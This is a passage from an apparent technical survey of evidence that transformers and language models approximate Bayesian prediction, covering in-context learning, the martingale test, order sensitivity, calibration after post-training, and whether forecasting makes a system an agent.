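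The mint from the previous section shows why loss rises when the source changes. Suppose a 0.8 coin has produced 20 more heads than tails, and someone secretly swaps it for a 0.2 coin. The new coin needs about 33 tosses to bring the difference back to zero. For most of that time, the Bayesian gives heads a probability near 0.8 when the true probability is 0.2, so its excess loss is about 1.2 bits per toss. A Bayesian whose prior allowed for swaps would recover much sooner, but one trained only on unswapped coins keeps giving the old evidence full weight.

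Errors that a network shares with the Bayes-optimal predictor are stronger evidence of a match than shared successes, because many sensible predictors converge on the right forecast when the source is familiar, but few would go wrong by the same amount. The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks, since, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show it. The close match in total loss just after the change is stronger evidence. Low training loss alone didn't guarantee these matches, because the relabelled and changed sequences are very improbable under the training distribution.

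### Which networks can do the inference

Agarwal and colleagues chose tasks that have exact answers and that no network could memorize. In one, a program draws a secret code that pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the sequence reveals the pairs one at a time. The Bayesian forecast for a new input gives zero probability to every output that has already appeared and equal probability to the rest. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, each with probability 1/4, so the entropy of the forecast is 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so a network has to eliminate the used outputs anew for each one.

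The researchers compared the entropy of the network's forecast with that of the exact forecast at every position. For a transformer with 2.7 million weights, the average difference over 2,000 new codes was 0.003 bits. Two forecasts can have the same entropy but assign different probabilities to the outputs, so the researchers also computed the KL divergence between them, which was about 0.001 bits for new inputs.

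Another task uses a hidden Markov model, a source with an unseen state that changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. Each sequence begins with the probabilities for its own source. To compute the exact posterior over the five hidden states, one multiplies each state's probability by its chance of emitting the observed symbol and rescales the results. One then uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state, and repeats the process. A transformer matched the exact entropies to within 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length. On sequences two and a half times as long, the average error was 0.029 bits.

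Performance at the training length can be a poor guide to performance on longer sequences. Transformers use attention to draw information from earlier positions, and the researchers trained a variant without attention in its top two layers. At the training length, the variant's error was only 0.0016 bits, about as close to Bayes-optimal as the full transformer, but its error reached 1.79 bits on the longest sequences.

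Every real transformer also has a limited context. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for hidden Markov sources, the error from seeing only a window of recent tokens shrinks exponentially as the window grows if new observations gradually remove the effect of a mistaken starting belief about the hidden state.

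Agarwal and colleagues also compared transformers with an LSTM, Mamba and a plain feed-forward network. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. Mamba is a newer recurrent design in which the current input controls how the memory changes. The feed-forward network received the whole context at once but had neither memory nor attention. The researchers also gave the transformer, LSTM and Mamba a recall task, in which each network received 16 pairs of arbitrary symbols and then had to produce the partner of one symbol.

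| Network | Secret code, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The LSTM did well on the secret code, where it only had to track which outputs had appeared. This fits the earlier successes of recurrent networks on coins, which need only two counts. The LSTM failed when it had to move probabilities between states by rules that differed from sequence to sequence, or to look up an earlier item by its content. These results come from one training procedure, and the details of training matter a great deal. The transformer in this comparison had more than 600 times the hidden-Markov error of the transformer of about the same size that was tuned for the task.

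### A planning task that training fails to teach

A network may be able to represent the best predictor and still not learn it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a small puzzle in which several paths lead outward from a central point. The context lists all the connections between points and names the starting point and a goal at the end of one path. The network has to write out the path from start to goal.

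Only the first step is hard, because choosing the right arm requires tracing a path to the goal. After that, each point has just one onward connection, which the network can look up in the list. Under teacher forcing, the context always contains the correct previous point, so this lookup works during training even if the network would have chosen the wrong arm. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) calls this a "Clever Hans" cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's cues. Once the network has learned the lookup, the later steps have almost no loss left to reduce, so training on them doesn't teach it to work out the whole path, and it keeps guessing the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan observed this failure in both transformers and Mamba.

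With five arms, the guess is right one time in five and gives a loss of 2.32 bits. The ideal loss is zero, because the context determines the answer. If such a decision came up once in a thousand tokens of otherwise perfectly predicted text, guessing would add only 0.0023 bits per token to the average loss. So a network could be closer to the optimum than many of Feder and Urbanke's transformers and still be unable to plan at all in this puzzle.

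The failure depends on how training presents the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan found preliminary evidence that training a model to predict several tokens ahead, without the correct earlier steps in its context, solves the problem. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) reports success on longer paths with ordinary teacher forcing, after adding pieces of the coming path to the training text as subgoals. The puzzle therefore shows that training doesn't always find the best predictor, but not that next-token training can never teach planning.

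### Generalizing when memorizing would score better

The networks discussed so far do worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor on their own training task and gain nothing in return. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that benefit from missing the optimum.

Each sequence in their experiments contains up to 16 examples. An example has eight input numbers and an output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The eight weights are the latent task. The researchers drew a fixed collection of training tasks in advance from a bell-shaped distribution, but the inputs and noise are always new. The loss is squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal prediction is the average of the posterior predictive distribution, and the experiments test only that average.

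Two Bayesian predictors serve as references. The memorizing predictor's prior contains only the tasks in the collection, and it is optimal for the training data. The generalizing predictor's prior is the whole bell-shaped distribution, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard statistical method. It is optimal for new tasks from that distribution.

With up to about 64 tasks in the collection, transformers matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks they moved towards the generalizing predictor, which gave them a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor would have had. Training on more sequences brought the networks closer to memorizing when the collection had up to 16,384 tasks, but closer to generalizing when it had 32,768 or more, even though the additional sequences contained no new tasks.

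Too little training does not seem to explain this result. Training smaller networks, which had a lower threshold, for four times as long did not change their threshold. Imprecise memorization of the tasks does not seem to explain it either. A memorizing predictor with blurred tasks did worse on new tasks than the transformers did, even with the amount of blur that worked best for new tasks.

Above the threshold, the networks' predictions match those of a Bayesian whose prior covers tasks that the training data never contained. The paper's title calls this learning "non-Bayesian" because that prior differs from the distribution of training tasks. Using it raises the loss on the training data, but by less as the number of tasks in the collection grows, because the two reference predictors become more alike. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, and adding layers to small networks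 raised it. Something in the network or the training procedure, other than the loss function, therefore favours the smoother prior.

Networks can also change from one predictor to the other during training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first approach the generalizing predictor and later specialize in the training tasks. Their loss on new tasks falls and then rises, while their performance on the training tasks keeps improving.

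Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They draw on a Bayesian theory of model selection in which the cost of a solution after n training examples is roughly

n × (average loss) + (complexity) × ln n

Here complexity measures how little the weights can vary without raising the loss. Suppose the generalizing solution loses 0.001 more per example than the memorizing one, but its complexity is lower by 100. The generalizing solution is then favored until n reaches about 1.4 million, after which the memorizing solution is favored. Complexity estimates from the trained networks supported this account. The account is only an analogy with Bayesian inference over weights, because ordinary training follows a single setting of the weights. Still, it explains why a less accurate solution can appear first and then disappear, and it means that the prior a network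 seems to have may depend on when its developers stop training.

### Recovering a prior from rollouts

Researchers usually infer a network's prior by comparing its predictions with those of a few candidate Bayesians. But different posteriors can give the same forecast. After heads, heads, tails, the Bayesian in the mint gives heads a probability of 0.68, and so does someone who is certain the coin's bias is 0.68.

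Rollouts can distinguish the two forecasters. If the second forecaster generates thousands of tosses by repeatedly sampling from its forecast, about 68% will be heads in every rollout. The Bayesian's rollouts differ because each sampled toss becomes evidence for the next forecast. A few extra heads make the 0.8 coin more probable, which makes further heads more probable. About 80% of these rollouts settle at 80% heads, and the others at 20%. The shares of rollouts that settle at each frequency match the Bayesian's posterior probabilities for the two coins.

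Aswadi and colleagues use this idea, called *predictive Monte Carlo*, to estimate a trained network's prior and posterior over latent tasks. They generate many long rollouts from a prompt and estimate the latent task from each one. For a coin, the estimate is the frequency of heads in the rollout. The distribution of these estimates approximates the network's posterior given that prompt, or its prior if the prompt is empty.

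A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti justifies this. If the probability of any sequence of tosses, however long, doesn't depend on their order, the process is equivalent to drawing a bias at random and tossing a coin with that bias. The frequency of heads in an endless rollout converges to the bias, so each rollout amounts to one random draw from the posterior.

Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a transformer trained on coins of every bias. For a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses, the estimates closely matched the exact posterior, whose mean is about 0.18. They then reproduced the two earlier findings on regression, coloured balls drawn from urns, and Markov chains. In all three settings, the recovered posterior moved from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training tasks grew. At intermediate numbers of tasks, it first resembled the generalizing posterior and later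 the memorizing one. With the urns, a comparison of predictions at the same prompt length had not shown the shift caused by the number of tasks.

The method assumes that the network's own rollouts are exchangeable, as de Finetti's theorem requires, at least in the long run. An exact Bayesian predictor for these sources meets this condition, but a trained network may not. When the researchers gave a regression network prompts from unfamiliar tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither reference. They could not tell whether the network departs from both references or the method fails on such prompts. Others have tried to check the required conditions on TabPFN, a widely used transformer for small data tables, but their results have so far been inconclusive.

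### Posteriors inside the network

A network can output the right forecasts without representing a posterior, so researchers have also looked for a posterior in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sequence. The best-known evidence of one is *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Shai and colleagues. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position and updates at each layer.

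Researchers trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. When a source has three hidden states, the posterior over them consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point. For one of the sources, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers looked for a two-dimensional linear projection of the activations that matched the exact posteriors, and they found one in which the activations formed nearly the same fractal. Because the projection is linear, the fractal must come from the network itself and not from the method of reading it.

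Agarwal and colleagues report that in the final layer of the Mamba network, activations on the hidden-Markov task fall into five clusters, one for each hidden state. They also removed parts of a trained transformer to see which ones the inference depends on. In the secret-code task, removing any layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention component in the first layer was especially important.

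Such interventions matter because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its forecasts. Mikulik and colleagues found that on some tasks, their translator could recover the Bayesian's summary about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. A large random memory tends to end up in a different state after every history, so a flexible enough translator can extract almost anything from it. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, makes the distinction exact by dividing excess log loss into two parts. A perfect internal posterior removes the part due to information lost in the network's internal representation, but not the part due to errors in turning that representation into a forecast.

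Finding a posterior in a system also doesn't show whether the system is an agent, because tracking evidence in a Bayesian way is useful both for forecasting and for choosing. Besides their prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on four gambling tasks, in which the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. This training rewarded winnings instead of using log loss. The networks became nearly optimal gamblers, and their memories again corresponded closely to the Bayesian's summary of the evidence.

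### What carries over to language models

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce nearly exact Bayesian prediction, so it is plausible that parts of a large language model work this way. But the experiments don't measure how close a language model comes to its own ideal. Feder and Urbanke's largest network has 26 million weights and no source uses more than 64 distinct tokens, whereas language models are thousands of times larger and have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. Natural text also has many more kinds of hidden structure, and nobody can calculate the ideal forecast for it.

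Larger networks probably come closer to the optimal predictor for their training data, but this may not help them with new tasks. In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, larger networks came closer to informed Bayes. In those of Raventós and colleagues, enlarging small networks raised the number of training tasks they needed before they would generalize. There too, the larger networks came closer to the optimum for their training data, but that optimum does poorly on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide a corpus of text into tasks or measure the diversity of those tasks, so we can't use their threshold to predict whether a language model will memorize or generalize.

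The results on artificial sources suggest patterns that researchers can test for in a language model without knowing its ideal loss. Feder and Urbanke expect that if language models resemble informed Bayes, they will keep making certain errors on text unlike their training data, however long the prompt. They also expect such models to adapt to a change partway through a text only as quickly as a predictor that assumes nothing has changed.

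## In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

The networks in those experiments trained on sequences that each had a latent task, so lowering the loss meant learning to infer the task. A language model's training text isn't arranged this way, yet the model also predicts better when its prompt contains examples, even though its weights stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give GPT-3 a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". They propose that a network learns to infer hidden properties of a text by training on ordinary documents, and that in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt.

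### A prompt as evidence about a concept

A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A predictor that recognizes a biography early has a lower loss on the rest of it, so training on log loss favours early recognition.

In Xie and colleagues' model, each document has a latent task, called a *concept* θ, which is drawn from a prior. A hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities depend on θ then produces the tokens. They assume that the network has learned the distribution of these documents exactly, so its forecast is the posterior predictive distribution, with concepts in place of the mint's coins.

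With one example in the prompt, many concepts remain plausible. After n examples, a rival concept's weight relative to the right concept, θ*, is its prior odds multiplied by exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio of the rival to θ* per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Once every rival's weight is negligible, the network makes about the same predictions as it would if it were told the task.

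### Why prompts that look unlike documents can work

A prompt that lists unrelated people might put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German". This would hardly ever happen in a biography, where "German" might instead come before a word like "physicist". Each join between two examples is therefore improbable under the concept that the examples illustrate, and may count as evidence against that concept. Standard theorems about Bayesian learning don't cover this case, because they usually assume that the data come from one of the hypotheses.

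Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still succeeds if the evidence inside each example outweighs the damage at the joins. For examples of k tokens, their *distinguishability condition* requires, for every rival θ,

Σ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up, over the k tokens, how much worse the rival predicts each token than θ* does. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from starting a new example abruptly and from the separator between examples, such as a line break. Suppose each example contains 3 bits of evidence for the biography concept over some rival, and the misleading evidence can offset at most 2 of them. The odds then at least double with each example on average, so ten examples multiply them by at least about 1,000. If the misleading evidence could reach 4 bits per example, the theorem would guarantee nothing, but the inference might still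 succeed because the bounds describe the worst case.

Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins between examples. If some other concepts are too similar to θ* to satisfy the condition, they predict similar answers, and Xie and colleagues show that the resulting error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each example.

The theorem guarantees that the most probable answer is right, but not that the network gives this answer the right probability, which is what log loss measures. It also assumes that the prompt's concept is among those that generated the training documents.

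### Tests on a synthetic corpus

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a corpus of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. The prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

In ablations, networks trained on documents from a single concept did not improve with more examples, and neither did networks trained on random transitions, whose training data included every pair of adjacent tokens. A network trained on the full corpus failed on prompts from five new concepts. In-context learning in GINC therefore depends on a mixture of concepts in training, and it selects among those concepts instead of learning new ones. This limit is not general, since the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues handled new tasks after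 training on enough different tasks.

The results below are for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens.

| Network | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues stress that the 16-layer transformer is more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss, but the margins of error on the two accuracies overlap. The LSTM is clearer evidence that loss on ordinary documents is a poor predictor of how a network handles these prompts, as it is for other improbable contexts. The LSTM's loss is slightly higher than the large transformers', yet it answers far more of the prompts correctly.

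Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples, differing by 10 to 40 percentage points between the 24 possible orders of the same four examples. An exact Bayesian predictor could also show some order effect here, because the order of tokens carries information in a hidden Markov model. Xie and colleagues did not calculate how large that effect would be.

### Examples with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models examples with random labels, so an admiring film review might be labeled "negative". Accuracy fell only slightly, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm trained on random labels would learn nothing useful. A post from the Stanford AI Lab uses these experiments to support the Bayesian account. If the model is locating a concept it learned in pretraining, the reviews, the format and the set of possible labels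 all help identify that concept, even if the pairing of reviews with labels does not.

Jerry Wei and colleagues later tested labels that were consistently reversed instead of random. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings of the labels, while large ones followed the reversal. A Bayesian predictor could also follow the reversal if its prior gave a small probability to "sentiment with the labels swapped", because consistently reversed labels are evidence for that concept and random labels are not.

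The account fits both results, but only after the fact, because nobody knows which concepts a language model has or what prior it puts on them. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any latent information that helps with in-context learning as a concept. This much freedom makes the account hard to refute with experiments on ordinary text. Stricter tests use simple random processes, for which researchers can calculate what a Bayesian would predict.

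### Coin flips in the prompt

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave open language models 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from the models. Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly affected the base models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing the models example tosses worked better. Three tosses improved the forecasts considerably, although some error remained even after 100.

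Reading a model's probabilities directly avoids a problem with inferring its prior from samples. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2024) found that models sometimes give nearly the same answer every time, even when sampling is random. A common method for recovering priors, which feeds each sampled answer into the next question, can then converge on a false prior.

Gupta and colleagues also tested sequences in which the first 50 tosses came from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 from a coin with a 25% chance. By the end, a Bayesian who assumes a single coin would put the chance of heads near 50%, the average of the whole sequence. The models adapted to the switch much faster. The researchers described this with a Bayesian update that multiplies the weight of all earlier tosses by a number γ after each new toss. A Bayesian who assumes a single coin has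 γ = 1, while the best fits for eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

The discount, which they call slight, compounds with each toss. For the base model Llama-3.1-8B, γ is 0.88, so a toss ten places back has 28% of the weight of the latest one. For its instruction-tuned version, γ is 0.47 and the same toss has about 0.05%. Even when γ is 0.91, the forecast rests on the equivalent of about 11 tosses, however many the prompt contains, so these models can never settle on a coin's bias the way a Bayesian who assumes the bias is fixed would.

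The finding also conflicts with Feder and Urbanke's expectation that a language model would adapt to a change partway through a text only as quickly as a predictor that assumes nothing has changed. But subjects, speakers and formats often change within a document, so a predictor with a good prior for text should give recent evidence more weight. The finding therefore doesn't show that the models depart from Bayesian inference altogether.

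The newest coin experiment gives less favourable results. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion weights, revealing 100 tosses one at a time in a conversation. The forecasts moved in the right direction, but the small models often stayed too close to 50%, and the large ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%. Some small models also gave visibly different forecasts when they received the same tosses in a single message. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether the overshooting comes from pretraining or post-training.

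### The martingale test

One can also test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other without knowing its prior. In the mint example, the Bayesian probability of heads after heads, heads, tails is 0.68. If the fourth toss is heads, the forecast for the fifth rises to about 0.765, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 0.5. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68, which is the present forecast. A Bayesian expects to learn from the next toss but does not expect it to raise or lower the forecast on average, because any foreseeable change should already be part of the forecast. A sequence whose expected future value equals its present value is called a martingale.

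*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains what goes wrong without this property. Suppose a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to generate the other 50. The generated results contain no new information. If generating them changes the model's average forecast, the change comes only from the model's own output. The paper calls this an "introspective hallucination".

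They gave the models a series of observations, sampled many continuations, and compared statistics of these with the range expected from a Bayesian.

| Data | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses, continued for 25 | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| 50 coin tosses, continued for 100 | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | More frequent departures |
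| 100 numbers from a bell curve, continued for 50 | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Clear departures in all but GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients described in words, continued for 40 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Departures in both |

These results rule out exact Bayesian inference only for predictors that treat the order of the observations as irrelevant. Falck and colleagues conclude more broadly that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. But a Bayesian who suspects that someone will swap in a fair coin at the tenth toss forecasts 0.68 for the fourth toss and something nearer 0.5 for the tenth, and so fails the test while obeying Bayes' rule. Language models are trained on many lists that change partway through, so they may reasonably assign some probability to a similar change in a list of tosses.

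Small errors also accumulate in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, Falck and colleagues note, it has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore put more weight on short continuations, where accumulated error is a weaker explanation for the departures on numbers and patients. They also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than the largest GPT-3 on coins because they had been through post-training.

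Passing the test would be evidence that a model behaves as if it had a distribution over a latent variable, since according to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), any forecaster with the martingale property does. This distribution generalizes the ordinary posterior. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) extends the test to transformers that choose actions, by checking whether the probability of each action stays the same on average as a network generates its own future actions and rewards.

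### The cost of order sensitivity

Language models' forecasts change when the examples are reordered, even if order is irrelevant and an exact Bayesian would give the same forecast for every arrangement. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* and ask how much it adds to log loss.

Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.68, and a model gives 0.60 when the tosses appear in one order and 0.76 in another. The average of the two forecasts equals the Bayesian forecast, but using a single order chosen at random gives an average excess loss of about 0.02 bits. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average excess loss of single orders always equals the excess loss of the averaged forecast plus a non-negative penalty for using one order. A model's forecasts can therefore be nearly Bayesian when averaged over orders, even if its forecast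 for any particular order is not.

The researchers mixed a 1% uniform forecast into each model's own. On sequences of 256 random binary digits, the excess loss for a single order was then 0.020 bits with the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits with the 14-billion-weight one. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. But after 256 observations, a forecast from the observed frequencies is almost the same as a Bayesian's. The two differ on short sequences, because a frequency counter gives zero probability to any symbol it hasn't seen. On these sequences, the averaged forecasts were clearly closer to the Bayesian's than to the frequency counter's. They were about as close to those of a rule that adds one to every count, which is itself Bayesian with a uniform prior.

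The order effect comes largely from positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses with and without these encodings, and the effect vanished in the models that lacked them. Removing the encodings from a language model would make its predictions much worse, since word order matters in most text.

The effect of order on log loss varies across practical tasks. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the loss by only 0.003 bits per question. When the prompt contained pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging over their order reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 with Llama-3.1-8B. A model with low log loss on coin flips may therefore still be sensitive to order on other tasks.

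### Loss against complexity

All these tests compare a model with a Bayesian whose prior the researchers chose. Raventós and colleagues found networks that matched a Bayesian with a broader prior than their training tasks justified. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict which prior a network will appear to have. They treat its forecast as a weighted average of the forecasts of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, with weights that depend on how well each explains the training data and how complex it is:

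log odds of memorizing = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is, and ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so ΔK grows with the number of tasks. Because of the exponent α, evidence grows more slowly than training. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would only double the evidence.

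Carroll and colleagues used a similar trade-off to explain why networks often generalize first and memorize later, but Wurgaft and colleagues used it to make numerical predictions. They fit only three numbers, α, γ and an exponent that rescales complexity, to 11 training runs. In regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average. In a classification task, it matched the networks' answers 92% of the time. It also worked for combinations of training time and number of tasks that they had not used for fitting.

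Wider networks memorized more, as if they penalized complexity less. On a task of predicting balls drawn from urns, networks kept moving slowly towards memorizing even when there were many training tasks. This contradicts the finding of Raventós and colleagues that, above a threshold number of training tasks, more training only brings networks closer to generalizing. The threshold may instead be the number of tasks above which the shift to memorizing takes longer than networks are trained in practice.

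Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. One objection is that a suitable prior makes almost any behaviour Bayesian. Their formula is less open to this objection because it has to account for many networks with three numbers. It covers only small transformers in settings with two plausible predictors, on sequences from the training tasks. "Rational" here describes the outcome of training, since nothing in the training program compares the two predictors or measures their complexity.

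### Matching, representing and computing a posterior

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian can mean that a model's outputs match a posterior predictive distribution, that the model represents a posterior, or that it computes its predictions using Bayes' rule.

Most of the evidence concerns outputs. The coin-flip experiments, the martingale test and the measurements of excess loss compare models' forecasts with a Bayesian's. Together they show that language models approximate Bayesian forecasts for some simple sources, with errors that depend on the model, the order and the length of the sequence. The GINC results are weaker evidence of a match because they measure accuracy, which depends only on the most probable answer.

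The fractal that Shai and colleagues found in activations is evidence that a network represents a posterior, but it comes from small transformers trained on artificial sources. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Chlon and colleagues read the number of ones and the sequence length almost perfectly from the activations. These two numbers determine the posterior over a coin's bias but are not a posterior.

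To test whether the network uses the information, Chlon and colleagues copied a small part of Qwen2.5-7B's activations from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the forecast 85% to 88% of the way towards the first prompt's forecast, while copying random parts had almost no effect. So the counts influence the forecast, but this isn't evidence that the network computes it by applying Bayes' rule. The Bayesian forecast for a coin requires only adding a constant to each count and dividing, and a network could learn this shortcut without multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

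Samanta and colleagues had models read a user's film ratings, infer which of four types the user belonged to, and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Predictions sometimes improved when the models were explicitly asked to assume the type they had inferred. In an exact Bayesian predictor, the posterior over types would already determine the prediction.

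Aswadi and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that the network's layers do something like gradient descent, adjusting an internal solution step by step to fit the examples. The same function can fit both this description and the Bayesian one. For example, ridge regression gives the average prediction of a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior, and gradient descent on squared error with a penalty on large weights reaches the same answer. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a related equivalence, under restrictive conditions, between adjusting a model's parameters to a context and letting a fixed model respond to it.

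The Bayesian account shows that a predictor can adapt to a new task without wanting to do well at it. The examples in the prompt change how probable each possible source of the text is, and the prediction changes accordingly. But showing that a network's outputs match those of Bayesian inference doesn't show what process produces them, so it doesn't rule out that the network also contains something with goals.

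### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration is a weaker requirement than Bayes-optimality, but researchers can measure it on real questions without knowing the ideal forecast. A common measure is *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and average the gaps. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.20.

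Log loss should produce calibrated probabilities, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training worsens their calibration, even when it improves their accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error by 13.1%. Presenting the questions in the chat format that most users see brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8%. The difference is consistent enough that *SupportCal* (2026) uses a model's own base version as a reference for correcting the post-trained model's confidence.

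Base models are poorly calibrated on some tasks. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics problems in every base model it tests, nearly all from overconfidence. Pretraining fits the probabilities of tokens in existing text, which doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in answers the model works out itself. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers then increased the overconfidence. A model can get more reward by concentrating probability on its best guess, even when that confidence isn't justified.

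Training with log loss again can restore calibration that a model lost during reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) starts from Qwen3-4B, whose post-training ended with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model on examples, including its own correct solutions, reduced its average calibration error to 0.034 across seven benchmarks. More reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but it did not make the confidence itself more reliable.

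## Whether reporting optimal probabilities makes a system an agent

Suppose a network's probabilities are as good as its training data allow. The simplest argument that such a network is an agent is that every forecast is a decision. This argument requires no evidence about what happens inside the network.

### Forecasting as a decision problem

Statisticians began to study forecasts this way because they wanted people to report probabilities honestly. In *Rational Decisions* (1992), the text of a 1951 lecture, Good suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. Leonard Savage and José Bernardo developed the approach in the 1970s.

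*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) describes a forecaster who reports a probability distribution q and, after an outcome x occurs, receives a reward that depends on both. The rule that sets the reward, called a scoring rule, is *proper* if reporting the true distribution maximizes the expected reward. The log score, log q(x), is log loss with the sign reversed, and it is proper by Gibbs' inequality.

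The case for calling a predictor an agent applies this to a network:

1. The network could output any of a vast number of probability distributions over the next token. These are its options.
2. When token x appears, the forecast q earns the log score log q(x). This is the network's utility.
3. If the network believes p, the expected utility of reporting q is −H(p) − KL(p‖q), which is highest when q = p.
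4. A near-optimal predictor reports almost exactly p.
5. It therefore takes an option with almost the highest expected utility.
6. A system that takes the option with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs, is a decision-theoretic agent.

In the rainy town, announcing 75% has the highest expected utility. On this argument, a program that announces 75% picks the best of its options, just as the resident who takes an umbrella does.

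For a human forecaster, premise 2 is a substantial assumption. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, points out that proper scoring rules implicitly assume the forecaster is risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average score. A forecaster who especially wants to avoid large misses might instead minimize the average of 1/q(x) rather than log 1/q(x). If the chance of rain is 75%, this forecaster should announce 63%.

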